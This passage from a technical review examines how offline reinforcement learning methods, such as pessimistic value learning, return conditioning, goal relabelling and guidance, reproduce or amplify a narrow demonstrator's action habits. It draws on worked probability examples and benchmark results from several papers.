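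Hopper-medium requires a different explanation, since policies trained with wrong rewards scored far above both cloning and the demonstrator. The hopper is a one-legged robot whose recording ends when it falls, so its longer recordings are also its better ones. In the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues removed the falls from the data so that falling would count as leaving the data. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low value to states outside the data, so it favours actions that keep the robot upright, and the robot scores well by continuing to hop.

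The last two rows show the limits of the effect, since the reward influenced what the policy learned when the data contained different behaviors. The more varied medium-replay data contain several ways to keep going, some much worse than others. With these data, the wrong rewards lowered the score by 24 to 53 points. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the reversed reward produced a score of 41.0, almost the same as the 40.7 that Li and colleagues report for the demonstrator in the medium data. This suggests that the policy followed the weaker of the two demonstrators, which the reversed reward favored.

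Expert data didn't protect every algorithm from incorrect rewards. On hopper-expert, CQL scored 101.2 with the true reward and 0.7 with either zero or random rewards. Implicit Q-learning, which is not explicitly pessimistic, fell from 110.3 to between 48.5 and 73.5. Decision Transformer, the return-conditioned method, was much less sensitive to the reward, scoring between 78 and 82 on halfcheetah-medium-expert under all four rewards. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it does not explicitly maximise returns.

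Li and colleagues also used the true reward to tune the degree of pessimism. For each dataset and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score. An engineer who had only the wrong reward could not do this, so the wrong-reward results probably look somewhat better than they would in practice, although Li and colleagues used new random seeds for the final runs.

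### Control through the data

These results imply that changing the reward may not change the behaviour. If a driver never waited at the junction, a strongly pessimistic learner will still cross even if an engineer labels every crossing as a failure, because the data contain no examples of waiting. Li and colleagues warn that offline reinforcement learning may likewise absorb gender or racial biases that relabelling the rewards can't easily correct, though they did not test data with such biases. Their results with mixed demonstrators suggest that relabelling is more likely to work when the log already contains enough examples of the preferred behaviour.

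The theory depends on which actions appear in the data at all, as well as how often they appear. An expert who makes a serious mistake 1% of the time produces data that are easy to clone, because the clone rarely repeats the mistake. A reward-maximising learner with a reversed reward might choose the mistake every time if the log contains enough examples of it to keep the penalty small. Li and colleagues note this difference, which means that low action diversity alone does not make a learner robust to wrong rewards.

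The same mechanism lets an engineer control behaviour by editing the data. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets in SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies performed comparably to specialised safety methods but remained unsafe on the circling tasks.

Later researchers have used wrong rewards mainly to check their benchmarks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies methods that infer a reward from people's preferences between recordings. If a policy does well on a dataset even with a wrong reward, a high score there is little evidence that an inferred reward is good. The paper therefore tests the three wrong rewards on each dataset and treats a dataset as unsuitable if they produce high performance. *Subspace Inference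 Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares true and zero rewards for the same reason, and states that on data from experts alone, offline algorithms largely ignore the reward and act much like cloning.

### The share of the common action

None of the evidence so far demonstrates amplification. Proposition 2 concerns loss, where actions vanish from a policy, and a clone reproduces the demonstrator's action shares on average. In the wrong-reward experiments on expert data, policies performed like the expert, but neither Li and colleagues nor Venuto and colleagues reported how often a policy took each action.

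The penalty formula suggests how amplification could occur without any information about the future. In the earlier example, the driver went on 80 crossings and waited on 20, with a success rate of 75% for both. The penalty lowers the value of going to 0.64 and the value of waiting to 0.53. A learner that always chooses the higher-valued action goes every time, so the share of going rises from 80% to 100% even though going works no better than waiting. This calculation assumes an idealised learner, and algorithms that keep some randomness in their policies would shift less.

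The offline PGIF experiments added PGIF to BRAC, which affects what would count as evidence for the 2021 warning. If a PGIF policy overused a common action, future information would be responsible only for the overuse beyond what BRAC produced by itself.

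## Theory of conditioning on the future

A learner that conditions on the future starts from the demonstrator's action shares, as a clone does, but then adjusts them according to the outcomes that followed each action. For a learner with unlimited data, Bayes' rule gives the exact size of this adjustment. We can use it to determine when narrow data lead the learner to reproduce the dataset's bias, and what else is needed for the learner to amplify it.

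### The formula and its odds form

Let *o* be a fact about the future, such as a return of 1 or arrival at a particular place. Training teaches the network to predict the recorded action from the state and *o*. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its output approaches the share of action a among the recorded visits to state s that ended in *o*. By Bayes' rule, that share is

π(a|s,o) = β(a|s) × P(o|s,a) / P(o|s)

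Here P(o|s,a) is the probability of outcome o after the demonstrator took action a in state s, and P(o|s) is that probability averaged over the demonstrator's actions in s. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the formula for returns, and the same reasoning applies to goals and latent summaries of the future.

Comparing two actions, a and b, removes P(o|s) and leaves the odds form:

π(a|s,o) / π(b|s,o) = [β(a|s) / β(b|s)] × [P(o|s,a) / P(o|s,b)]

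The learner multiplies the demonstrator's odds of choosing one action over another by a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the outcome followed each action. This in effect weights each action by its number of successes, so an action with a mediocre success rate can dominate the conditioned policy if the demonstrator tried it often enough.

The formula has uses besides copying. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) divides the conditioned probability of an action by its ordinary probability and uses the ratio to decide how much credit the action deserves for a later reward. If the action made no difference to the future, the ratio is 1 and the reward drops out of the comparison between actions. The division also removes the demonstrator's preference, but it is impossible for an action the demonstrator never took.

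*GraphHCA* (2026) derives a simpler version for language-model agents in settings where each action leads to exactly one next state. The ratio is then the success rate from the next state divided by the success rate from the current state. This could help with rare actions, because any other trajectories that reach the same next state by different routes also provide evidence about the chance of success after the rare action. The derivation assumes that the chance of success from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

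### A 95/5 demonstrator

Suppose that in some state an expert takes one action 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. The table shows the rare action's share after the user requests success.

| Success after the rare action | Success after the common action | Likelihood ratio | Rare action's share after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 5% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
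| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 | 98.1% |

Suppose the rare action is taken in 5% of visits and succeeds 90% of the time, while the common one succeeds 60% of the time. Then 1,000 visits contain 45 successes after the rare action and 570 after the common one. Conditioning on success therefore raises the rare action's share from 5% to 45/615, or 7.3%. The policy's overall success rate rises only from 61.5% to 62.2%, although always taking the rare action would give 90%. For the policy to choose both actions equally often, the rare action would have to be 19 times as likely to succeed as the common one (a likelihood ratio of 19), which is possible only if the common action succeeds at most about 5% of the time.

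If the recorded success rates are reversed, with 90% for the common action and 60% for the rare one, the rare action's share falls to 3.4%. This adjustment is sensible if the common action is better. If the two actions work equally well and something else caused the difference in the records, the adjustment amplifies the dataset's bias.

### The entropy limit

If an expert always takes the same action, every outcome is exactly as likely after that action as it is under the expert's behaviour in general. The ratio in the formula is therefore 1 for every outcome, and the conditioned policy is identical to a clone of the expert.

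Information theory extends this to experts who vary a little. The mutual information I(A;F|S) measures how much the future F reveals about the action A once the state S is known. It equals H(A|S) − H(A|S,F), the uncertainty about the action before seeing the future minus the uncertainty after. The second term cannot be negative, so I(A;F|S) cannot exceed H(A|S). With a 95/5 split, the limit is 0.29 bits per decision, whether the learner receives a single score or a complete video of what happened next.

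The information actually available is usually much smaller. If the rare action succeeds 90% of the time and the common one 60%, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides only 0.016 bits about which action the expert took. With an even split between the same two actions, it would provide 0.091 bits, nearly six times as much. Knowing the outcome can reduce the average training loss, measured in bits, by at most these amounts, so a network trained on narrow data gains little by using it. Distant goals reveal even less about the present action.

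Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, study this quantity with the return as the future. They argue that credit assignment is hard because actions carry little information about returns, not because rewards are rare. Adding a constant to every reward, they point out, makes rewards frequent without making the task easier. By their measure, a nearly deterministic demonstrator makes credit assignment hard in any task, because the information its actions carry about returns cannot exceed the entropy of those actions, which is small.

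The limit applies to the average over outcomes, and a single outcome can reveal much more. If only the rare action can produce the requested outcome, that action's share rises from 5% to 100%. Requesting a particular outcome can also make a policy more varied, although Harutyunyan and colleagues note that conditioning generally lowers the entropy of the action distribution. When the rare action is the better one, requesting success raises the entropy from 0.29 to 0.38 bits, while requesting failure lowers it to 0.10 bits.

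Averaging over outcomes also matters for methods that sample a latent from a prior. Suppose a policy learns to predict recorded actions from a latent summary of the future, and at test time latents are sampled in each state as often as they occurred there in the data. By the law of total probability, the resulting actions follow β exactly. Even if each latent almost determines the action, the policy still takes the common action 95% of the time. PGIF's policy is instead trained to maximise estimated value, so this result does not establish how PGIF behaves.

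### What amplification requires

Conditioning therefore reproduces the demonstrator's bias when the actions have equal success rates or when the demonstrator always chooses the same action. It amplifies the bias only if the data overstate how well the common action works relative to the alternatives. A hidden confounder can cause this, for example when the driver saw cross traffic that the camera missed.

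Chance can also change an action's share in a small log. Suppose both actions have a 60% chance of success, and the log contains 95 common choices, 57 of them successful, and five rare ones. In about 32% of such logs, the rare action succeeds at most twice, so its share falls from 5% of all choices to 3.4% or less of the successful ones. In about 34%, it succeeds four or five times and its share rises. As with cloning, these errors cancel out across many logs but not within a single one.

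The choice of outcome matters too, because requesting a high return can favor an action with a low average return. In one example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a safe action always returns 0.99, and a gamble returns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The demonstrator chooses each half the time. If the user requests a return of 1, the policy always gambles, because the safe action never returns exactly 1. If the demonstrator had gambled 95% of the time, the same request would have raised this to 100%, although the gamble's average return is about a hundredth of the safe action's. Requesting 0.99 would make the policy choose the safe action, but the user would have to know to request that value.

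### A guarantee for return-conditioned policies

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of the return that the user requests. Their Theorem 1 covers a learner with unlimited data in a task of H steps, where each step pays between 0 and 1. It has three assumptions:

- *Return coverage*: from every starting state, the demonstrator achieves the requested return with probability at least α.
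- *Near determinism*: each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most ε. The starting state can still be random.
- *Consistency*: the program subtracts each reward from the requested return as the reward arrives, as Decision Transformer does.

The average shortfall is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H².

With ε = 0.01 and H = 10, the bound is 4 if half the trajectories achieve the requested return. If only 5% do, the bound is 22, which is useless because the maximum return is 10. For these values, the bound is informative only if more than one in eight of the demonstrator's trajectories achieve the return. If the return depends on taking, at two separate steps, an action that the demonstrator chooses 5% of the time, α is at most about 0.0025 and the bound exceeds 400.

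An expert's data may satisfy the theorem's conditions well despite containing few different actions. If nearly every trajectory achieves the requested return, α is close to 1 and the bound is only about 3. But the user is then requesting what the expert already achieves, and the theorem doesn't guarantee anything better. To improve on the expert, the user has to request a return that is rare in the data, which weakens the guarantee.

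In a fully deterministic task ε is 0, so the bound is 0 for any positive α. The policy is then optimal if the user requests the best achievable return and the demonstrator sometimes achieved it. In practice, it still matters how rare that return is, because the learner needs enough examples. A second theorem adds an error that also grows with 1/α. This error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving it would take sixteen times as much data.

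### Noise, later choices and separate recordings

Another two-action example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows that noise can limit how well a conditioned policy performs, whatever return the user requests. The good action gives a return of 1 with probability 1 − ε and the bad one with probability ε, while the demonstrator takes the good action only a fraction ε of the time. With ε = 0.05, the demonstrator's average return is 0.095, and its odds of taking the good action are 1 to 19. Requesting a return of 1 multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio of 19, so the policy takes each action half the time and averages 0.5. This is more than five times the demonstrator's average, but always taking the good action would average 0.95. Requesting 0, the only other return in the data, would make the policy worse.

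In this example, reducing ε makes the rewards less noisy but also makes the demonstrator more biased. The two effects cancel, so the policy still takes the good action half the time. If the demonstrator's share of good actions stays at 5% while the noise falls to 0.1%, the conditioned policy takes the good action 98% of the time. The policy can therefore favor a rare good action if that action produces more of the recorded successes than the common action does by luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that in nearly deterministic tasks, requesting high returns can keep the policy from copying the demonstrator's habits.

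Even without noise, the demonstrator's later choices can mislead the learner. In another of their examples, after the better first action, each rewarded step adds 1, but the demonstrator takes the rewarded action only 10% of the time. After the worse first action, each rewarded step adds 0.5, and the demonstrator takes the rewarded action half the time. A total of 5 requires five rewarded steps after the better action and ten after the worse one, with probabilities proportional to 0.1⁵ and 0.5¹⁰. The likelihood ratio therefore favours the worse first action by about 98 to 1. In a task of 20 steps, the policy would prefer the better action only if the user requested a total above 10, but fewer than one trajectory in ten billion reaches such a total.

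This matters for narrow data because a demonstrator may be unskilled at whatever follows an action it rarely takes. P(o|s,a) measures how well the action worked for the demonstrator, not how well it would work for someone who knew what to do next. Value-based methods can avoid this problem by learning the best continuation from individual steps.

They can also stitch recordings together, which conditioning cannot do in general. In another example, one set of recordings starts at one place, sometimes passes through a junction, and always takes the bad action there. Another set starts elsewhere and earns a reward of 1 by taking the good action at the junction. No single recording leads from the first starting place to that reward, so a return-conditioned policy may not learn that route even from unlimited data of this kind.

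### Repeated conditioning

A conditioned policy can also act in the environment, collect new trajectories and learn from them. Over many rounds, this can turn a small adjustment into a reversal of the demonstrator's preference. In a one-step task with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, for example, each round multiplies the rare action's odds by 1.5. Its share starts at 5%, passes one half in the eighth round and exceeds 95% in the fifteenth.

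*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of repetition for an older algorithm that weights each action by the return that followed it. Each round multiplies an action's probability by Q(s,a)/V(s), where V(s) is the average return from the state. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the Bayes formula with success as the outcome. The paper proves that the expected return never falls from one round to the next and that the policy converges to an optimal one. The proof assumes exact values and a learner that treats states separately, so it does not cover neural networks.

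The proof also shows why narrow data slow improvement in the first rounds. In a one-step task, the gain from a round equals the variance of Q across the policy's actions divided by the mean of Q. Suppose a policy takes one action 5% of the time, with a 90% success rate, and another 95% of the time, with a 60% success rate. The gain is then 0.0043/0.615, or 0.7 percentage points. If the policy took each action half the time, the gain would be 3 points. A policy that always takes the same action gains nothing, no matter how many rounds follow.

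Finite batches can also narrow the policy by chance. Suppose two actions work equally well, the policy initially chooses one of them 95% of the time, and the learner refits the policy to the successes in a new batch after each round. The actions' shares then drift at random until one action disappears, after which it cannot return. The initially common action is the one that remains in about 95% of runs. Its average share across runs stays at 95%, but almost every finished policy is narrower than the demonstrator's.

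New data do stop the bias from a hidden confounder from growing, but they don't undo it. Suppose two actions work equally well, but a hidden confounder gives the common action a recorded success rate of 90% and the rare one 60%. The first round lowers the rare action's share from 5% to 3.4%. When the learner then acts without the demonstrator's hidden knowledge, the two actions succeed equally often in its own data, so the share stays at 3.4%.

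#### Learning from several commands

*Upside-down reinforcement learning* repeats conditioning with many different commands, each specifying a goal and a number of steps. After every batch, the learner applies goal relabelling to each stretch of a trajectory and learns to predict the stretch's first action from the new label. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, show that this changes the formula, because relabelling mixes trajectories produced under different commands. Each round therefore starts from the policy's average behaviour across commands, and some of the progress on any one command is lost.

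The problem appears in an example with two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its matching goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time, and users request the goals equally often. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. After one round of relabelling, the policy takes the matching action only 60% of the time, so it succeeds 52% of the time, and further rounds don't improve it. Training that starts from the best policy lowers its success rate from 60% to 52% in a single round.

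When both goals are requested equally often, neither action takes over. When 95% of commands request the first goal, the same formula gives an average policy that consists mostly of that goal's action, and each round starts from that average. A learner that begins with an even split between the actions takes the wrong action on 40% of requests for the rarer goal after one round, and on 94% after ten. In the long run, it always takes the common goal's action, whatever the command. This amplification requires only noisy actions and unequal demand, not expert data or hidden knowledge. In this example, it occurs whenever more than 60% of commands request the same goal.

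The problem disappears in a deterministic environment, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the policy is optimal there after one round, provided the initial policy gives every action some probability. A demonstrator that never takes some actions doesn't meet this condition. They also prove that performance stays close to optimal after any fixed number of rounds if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In some noisier environments, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can change performance abruptly.

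If the learner keeps only trajectories that achieved their original command, the method becomes the older reward-weighted algorithm and converges to an optimal policy, but it learns more slowly because it discards much of the data. Some implementations draw their commands from the highest returns so far. Štrupl and colleagues found in a 2025 analysis that this can help when the only returns are 0 and 1, because the collection fills with attempts at a return of 1 that succeeded. It can hurt when high returns are mostly luck and attempts to reach them often end badly, because the learner then neglects moderate returns that it could achieve reliably.

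### Guidance

*Guidance* strengthens the effect of conditioning without new data. It raises the outcome's likelihood to a power w, making the policy proportional to β(a|s) × P(o|s,a)^w. With w = 0 the policy is a clone of β, with w = 1 it is the ordinary conditioned policy, and a larger w exaggerates the differences between actions. In the odds form, the learner raises the likelihood ratio to the power w.

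In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) apply the technique to policies that start with random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. They train one network to do this both with and without information about the outcome, by hiding that information in 10% of training examples. At each step, the program computes the refinement both ways and moves from the result without outcome information towards the result with it, going past the second result if w is above 1. The user can therefore change w after training. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) combines the two versions in a similar way for policies that do not refine noise.

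Frans and colleagues prove that guidance never lowers expected return below the demonstrator's if the likelihood increases with the action's true advantage, which is Q(s,a) minus the state's average value. They assume exact advantages and exact sampling. For a suitable choice of likelihood, increasing w has the same effect as weakening behaviour regularisation.

In the 95/5 example, w = 3 raises the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to about 3.4, and the share of the rare but better action from 7.3% to 15%. That share passes one half only when w exceeds 7. If the two actions are equally good but a hidden confounder reverses their recorded success rates, w = 3 lowers the rare action's share to 1.5%, compared with 3.4% for ordinary conditioning. Guidance applies the same faulty ratio three times, whereas repeated rounds in the environment would have replaced it with new evidence. When both actions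 have equal records, or the demonstrator never varies, no value of w changes the policy. Normalised methods divide out the demonstrator's share, which removes the demonstrator's habit but not errors in the likelihood ratio.

Guidance usually improved performance in the goal-reaching experiments by Frans and colleagues, which compared w = 3 with w = 1 on 24 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, without a value function. The average success rate was higher on 17 tasks, lower on three and unchanged on four, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The success rate rose from 4% to 30% in the largest point-navigation maze, and from 13% to 37% on a task that involved moving a single cube using camera images. It fell from 46% to 41% in a point-navigation maze with teleporters. The experiments did not vary action diversity or report how often the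 policies chose each action, so they do not show how stronger conditioning affects habits learned from a narrow demonstrator.

The theory doesn't explain all of the benefit. In separate experiments, Frans and colleagues used a value function to label each recorded action as above or below average. With perfect labels, the likelihood would be either 0 or 1, and raising it to a higher power would change nothing. They still found that changing w could improve performance, so the practical method must differ from the ideal formula in a way that affects performance.

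In the exact formula, an action with zero probability under β keeps zero probability for every w, but a program that refines continuous actions step by step only approximates the formula and can overshoot into actions outside the data. Frans and colleagues report that performance rises with w up to a point, after which the method diverges. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) reports that guidance from a value function can also push actions away from the data unless the program takes cautious steps. *ReGuide* (2026) applies guidance in repeated rounds and updates the policy after each round with new data from the environment. Its guidance model learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

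## Benchmark experiments with return-conditioned and goal-conditioned policies

A neural network trained on a finite log can perform better or worse than the formulas for an ideal conditioned policy predict. In a simulator, researchers can change the reward or the distance to the goal, keep the rest of the task fixed, and measure the effect on the trained policy.

### One demonstrator with three rewards

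Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested their theory on a point that moves around a flat plane with a goal region in the centre. A random walk that drifted towards the top right produced the data, 100 trajectories of 400 steps each. The comparison covered six methods:

- *Cloning*: ordinary behavioural cloning, and a version that copies only the trajectories with the highest returns.
- *Value-based learning*: implicit Q-learning (IQL), and TD3+BC, which adds a cloning penalty to a standard algorithm.
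- *Return conditioning*: Decision Transformer, which reads the recent history, and RvS, a smaller network that receives only the current state and the target.

The researchers scored the random walk with three rewards. The dense reward was 1 in the goal region and decreased gradually with distance from it. The sparse reward was 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The third, which they call the ring of fire, was 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 everywhere else.

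With the dense reward, the return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as IQL. They struggled with the sparse reward, and with the ring of fire they never achieved a positive return. The ring is larger than the goal region, so a random walk that reached the goal had usually spent more time in the ring, making its return negative. The policies therefore had few, if any, positive returns to learn from.

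The same random walk chose the actions in all three cases, so low action diversity cannot explain this failure. The reward changed how many trajectories had a high return. Where the policy failed, almost none did, so the data lacked the coverage that the theorem on return conditioning requires.

Another test in the same plane, with a wall added, shows more directly how a common action influences the policy. In the easier dataset, some recordings began at the test position and moved up, while others began on the left and went to the goal. RvS combined them almost as well as the value-based methods. Brandfonbrener and colleagues then added recordings that began at the test position and went right, away from the useful trajectories, so that going right became the most common first action. With this change, RvS did no better than cloning the best trajectories.

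They conclude that the requested return did not produce the earlier success. RvS had followed the demonstrator's usual action, which in the easier dataset happened to lead to states where the return did indicate the way to the goal. RvS seems to have reproduced the dataset's bias, although the paper reports scores, not how often each policy went right. TD3+BC also struggled with the harder dataset, so the same data can mislead a method that doesn't use future information.

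### Human and expert pen demonstrations

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the value-based methods outperformed both cloning and return conditioning on most of the D4RL datasets they tried. The gap was widest on AntMaze, where the demonstrator's actions vary widely and the learner has to stitch trajectories together.

The results differed for the simulated hand that twirls a pen. With 25 human demonstrations, the return-conditioned policies outperformed the clones. Decision Transformer also beat IQL, RvS roughly matched it, and TD3+BC was highly unstable. With 5,000 trajectories from the expert program, the value-based methods recovered.

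Return conditioning compared best with the other methods on the 25 human pen demonstrations and worst on the varied AntMaze data. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple form of the 2021 warning, in which future information does the most damage when the data come from a few expert demonstrations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the good pen result to demonstrations that were already good but not optimal, and to a reward at most steps. A high target return was therefore within the range of the data, and the returns could separate better attempts from worse ones. The value-based methods had to estimate the values of actions with very few examples to correct their estimates.

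The comparison has weaknesses as a test of action diversity. The human dataset is small, but the study did not measure how much its actions vary. The expert dataset is 200 times larger and comes from a program instead of a person, so the value-based methods could have recovered for more than one reason. The study also used three seeds and reported each method at the setting that scored best in the simulator.

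A policy can score well by copying the habits of a good demonstrator. The pen results are evidence against the claim that future information lowers performance on small expert datasets, but they don't show whether this information makes the policy copy the expert more closely.

### Targets above the best recorded return

Users usually set high targets for return-conditioned policies, and these targets often exceed every return in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a request for extrapolation, because the training objective does not determine how the policy should act at such a target.

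Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a policy's achieved return changes with its target return. When a policy was unreliable, its achieved return followed the target until the target was near the best return in the data, then dropped sharply. On walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, this happened to RvS with the medium-replay data, which mostly has low returns. RvS remained stable with the medium and medium-expert data, and Decision Transformer remained stable with all three datasets.

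The difference came from how the networks receive the target. Decision Transformer receives states and returns as separate items in a sequence, so its attention layers can give little weight to an unfamiliar return. RvS receives the state and the target together, so it can't separate them. When Nguyen and colleagues joined each state to its return in Decision Transformer, its performance also fell quickly at targets outside the data.

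Decision Transformer is therefore reliable partly because it can ignore the target return it is given. This fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that training it on wrong rewards barely changed its scores. A target that is too high will not make such a policy fail, but the policy can only imitate the recorded behaviour.

#### Weighting and conservative training

Nguyen and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. One part samples high-return trajectories more often during training, without discarding the rest. Each trajectory's sampling weight includes the factor exp(−d/κ), where d is how far its return falls below the best recorded return and κ is the gap between that best return and the 90th percentile. This factor is therefore about 37% as large for a trajectory at the 90th percentile as for the best one. Another factor limits how far the new distribution moves from the original.

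The other part is a conservative penalty for RvS. The program takes trajectories from the top 5%, raises their return labels to at least the highest return in the data, and trains the policy to output the same recorded actions. The policy thus learns to respond to a request for an impossibly high return by acting as the demonstrator did on its best attempts.

The table gives some of the results on the D4RL scale, averaged over ten seeds. The target was always the expert's return, even where the data contained no returns close to it. Decision Transformer received only the weighting.

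| Dataset | RvS | RvS with remedy | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

On halfcheetah, RvS collapsed when trained on data from a single medium program and on the more varied replay data. It did well once the data included expert trajectories, probably because the expert's return was then within the data's range. As in the point-mass test, the range of recorded returns mattered more than the variety of actions.

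Capping the target at the best recorded return would be a simpler fix, but the best target for RvS differed between datasets. Of the targets tried, 80% of the recorded maximum worked best on walker2d-medium and 100% on the other two walker2d datasets. The full remedy avoids tuning the target, which would require trial runs in the environment.

The conservative penalty makes the policy safer at high target returns by tying it more closely to the demonstrator. The policy still doesn't deliver the return the user requested, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether any method can reliably do so from such data. CQL, a value-based method, had a higher average, at 80.6.

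### Distant goals and the next action

Even a target within the data may provide little guidance on which action to take. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that when the success criterion matches the real objective, conditioning on success fails by being too conservative. The policy hardly departs from the demonstrator's behavior if the choice of action has little influence on success.

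*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) found a related problem with goal relabelling, in which policies trained on distant goals became worse at reaching nearby ones.

#### The oracle planner

A policy may fail to reach a distant goal because it learned badly or because a longer route has more steps at which to fail. An ordinary test doesn't separate these explanations when the policy was trained only on nearby goals, because the distant goal is also unlike any in its training data.

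Zhou and colleagues solved this with an *oracle planner*, a program that gives the policy a series of ideal intermediate goals, each a fixed number of steps ahead. The overall task and the distance to each intermediate goal are the same for every policy, and the policies differ only in how far away the goals were in training.

The experiments used four simulated manipulation tasks, three of which involve moving two, three or four cubes. One set of runs drew training goals from a geometric distribution, which makes nearby states the most likely goals but allows distant ones. Another set drew goals evenly from all states up to a maximum distance and then raised that maximum.

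Cloned policies performed much worse as the training goals became more distant, even though the planner still gave them nearby goals at test time. The performance of policies trained with reinforcement learning fell less, by an amount that depended on the training objective and the type of policy. Policies trained on goals drawn from a geometric distribution could still perform well when some of those goals were far away, so the maximum distance did not determine performance by itself.

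#### Why the information decays

The explanation starts from the mutual information between the action and the future, given the state. Here the future is the goal G, so the quantity is I(A;G|S). Zhou and colleagues prove that it cannot increase as the goal moves further into the future. An action affects a distant state only through the states in between, so the distant state cannot contain more information about the action than they do.

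A goal provides less information about an action when different routes lead to it. Suppose a driver turns left at a city block on 80% of trips and right on 20%, and both routes lead to the same bridge. A goal one street after the turn fully identifies the action, so it provides 0.72 bits, the full entropy of the choice. The bridge provides no information about the turn, so a cloned policy with the bridge as its goal turns left 80% of the time, as it would without a goal.

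Zhou and colleagues give two common causes of merging. A demonstrator can make a mistake and later correct it, ending in the same place as someone who made no mistake. A task can also have several good solutions. For example, a demonstrator can move three cubes to their final positions in six different orders, and the finished arrangement is the same whichever cube moved first.

Another theorem limits how far the ideal policy can depart from the demonstrator's habits. The distance is measured as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. For a clone, the average squared distance from β(a|s) is at most I(A;G|S) in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the goals carry 0.01 nats of information about the action on average, the typical change in an action's probability is at most 10 percentage points.

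For reinforcement learning, the limit has an additional term, Δ²/8α², averaged over states and goals, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the recorded actions and α controls how strongly the policy stays near the data. This term explains why values can protect a policy when the goal provides little information, but it shrinks as the goal gets farther away. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.99, wasting one step lowers the value by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away.

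In these results, narrow demonstrations and distant goals both limit I(A;G|S), the information the goal gives about the action once the state is known. This information cannot exceed H(A|S), even for the nearest goal, and it decreases as the goal gets farther away. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a state, both the information and the difference in value between recorded actions are zero in that state.

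The decay result assumes that the demonstrator chooses each action from the current state alone, which the waypoint-following AntMaze controller does not do. If a demonstrator is heading for a particular destination, a later state may reveal it better than an earlier state does.

#### Random goals and sensitivity

The theorem concerns an average over the training goals, so it doesn't by itself explain why a network should get worse at reaching nearby goals, which still carry useful information. To test whether uninformative goals damage learning in general, Zhou and colleagues replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the training goals with arbitrary states from the dataset. Success with nearby goals fell consistently for every algorithm.

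A clone that conditioned exactly on the goal should change little. Suppose a small region near the robot contains 1 in 100 of the true future goals and 1 in 10,000 of the random ones. If half the goals are random, only about 1% of the training examples with a goal in that region are unrelated examples. An ideal learner would still use the goal almost as before. The decline therefore seems to come from how a network learns across many goals, though some decline would be unsurprising with half as many informative examples.

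Zhou and colleagues then measured how sensitive a policy's action was to small changes in its inputs. The derivatives of the action with respect to the state and the goal form the *input Jacobian*. As the training goals became more distant, the goal accounted for less of this sensitivity and the state for more. This shift appeared at every test distance, including short ones. In cloned policies, the goal's share fell sharply. Adding random goals had a similar effect.

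A policy that hardly responds to its goal acts almost entirely on the state, and it has learned from training what the demonstrator usually did in that state. The sensitivity measurements support this account only indirectly, because they cover only small changes around particular inputs and the study did not count how often the policies chose the demonstrator's most common action.

#### Sobolev bootstrapping

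If insensitivity to the goal causes the decline, restoring sensitivity should improve performance. Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy called *Sobolev bootstrapping*, which uses a teacher policy trained only on nearby goals (10 steps ahead in the cube tasks) and a student policy that learns to reach goals at all distances.

The method extends SAW, an earlier algorithm by two of the same researchers. For a distant goal, SAW takes a waypoint from later in the recorded trajectory and trains the student to match the teacher's action distribution for that waypoint. Waypoints that make more progress get more weight. Sobolev bootstrapping adds a penalty on the squared difference between the student's and teacher's derivatives with respect to the state, so the student learns both which action to take and which parts of the scene should affect it. The penalty leaves out the goal derivatives because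 the two policies receive different goals.

The table gives success rates in percent on OGBench, a public benchmark for goal-reaching, averaged over eight seeds.

| Task | Goal-conditioned cloning | SAW | SAW with Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 6 | 72 | 86 |
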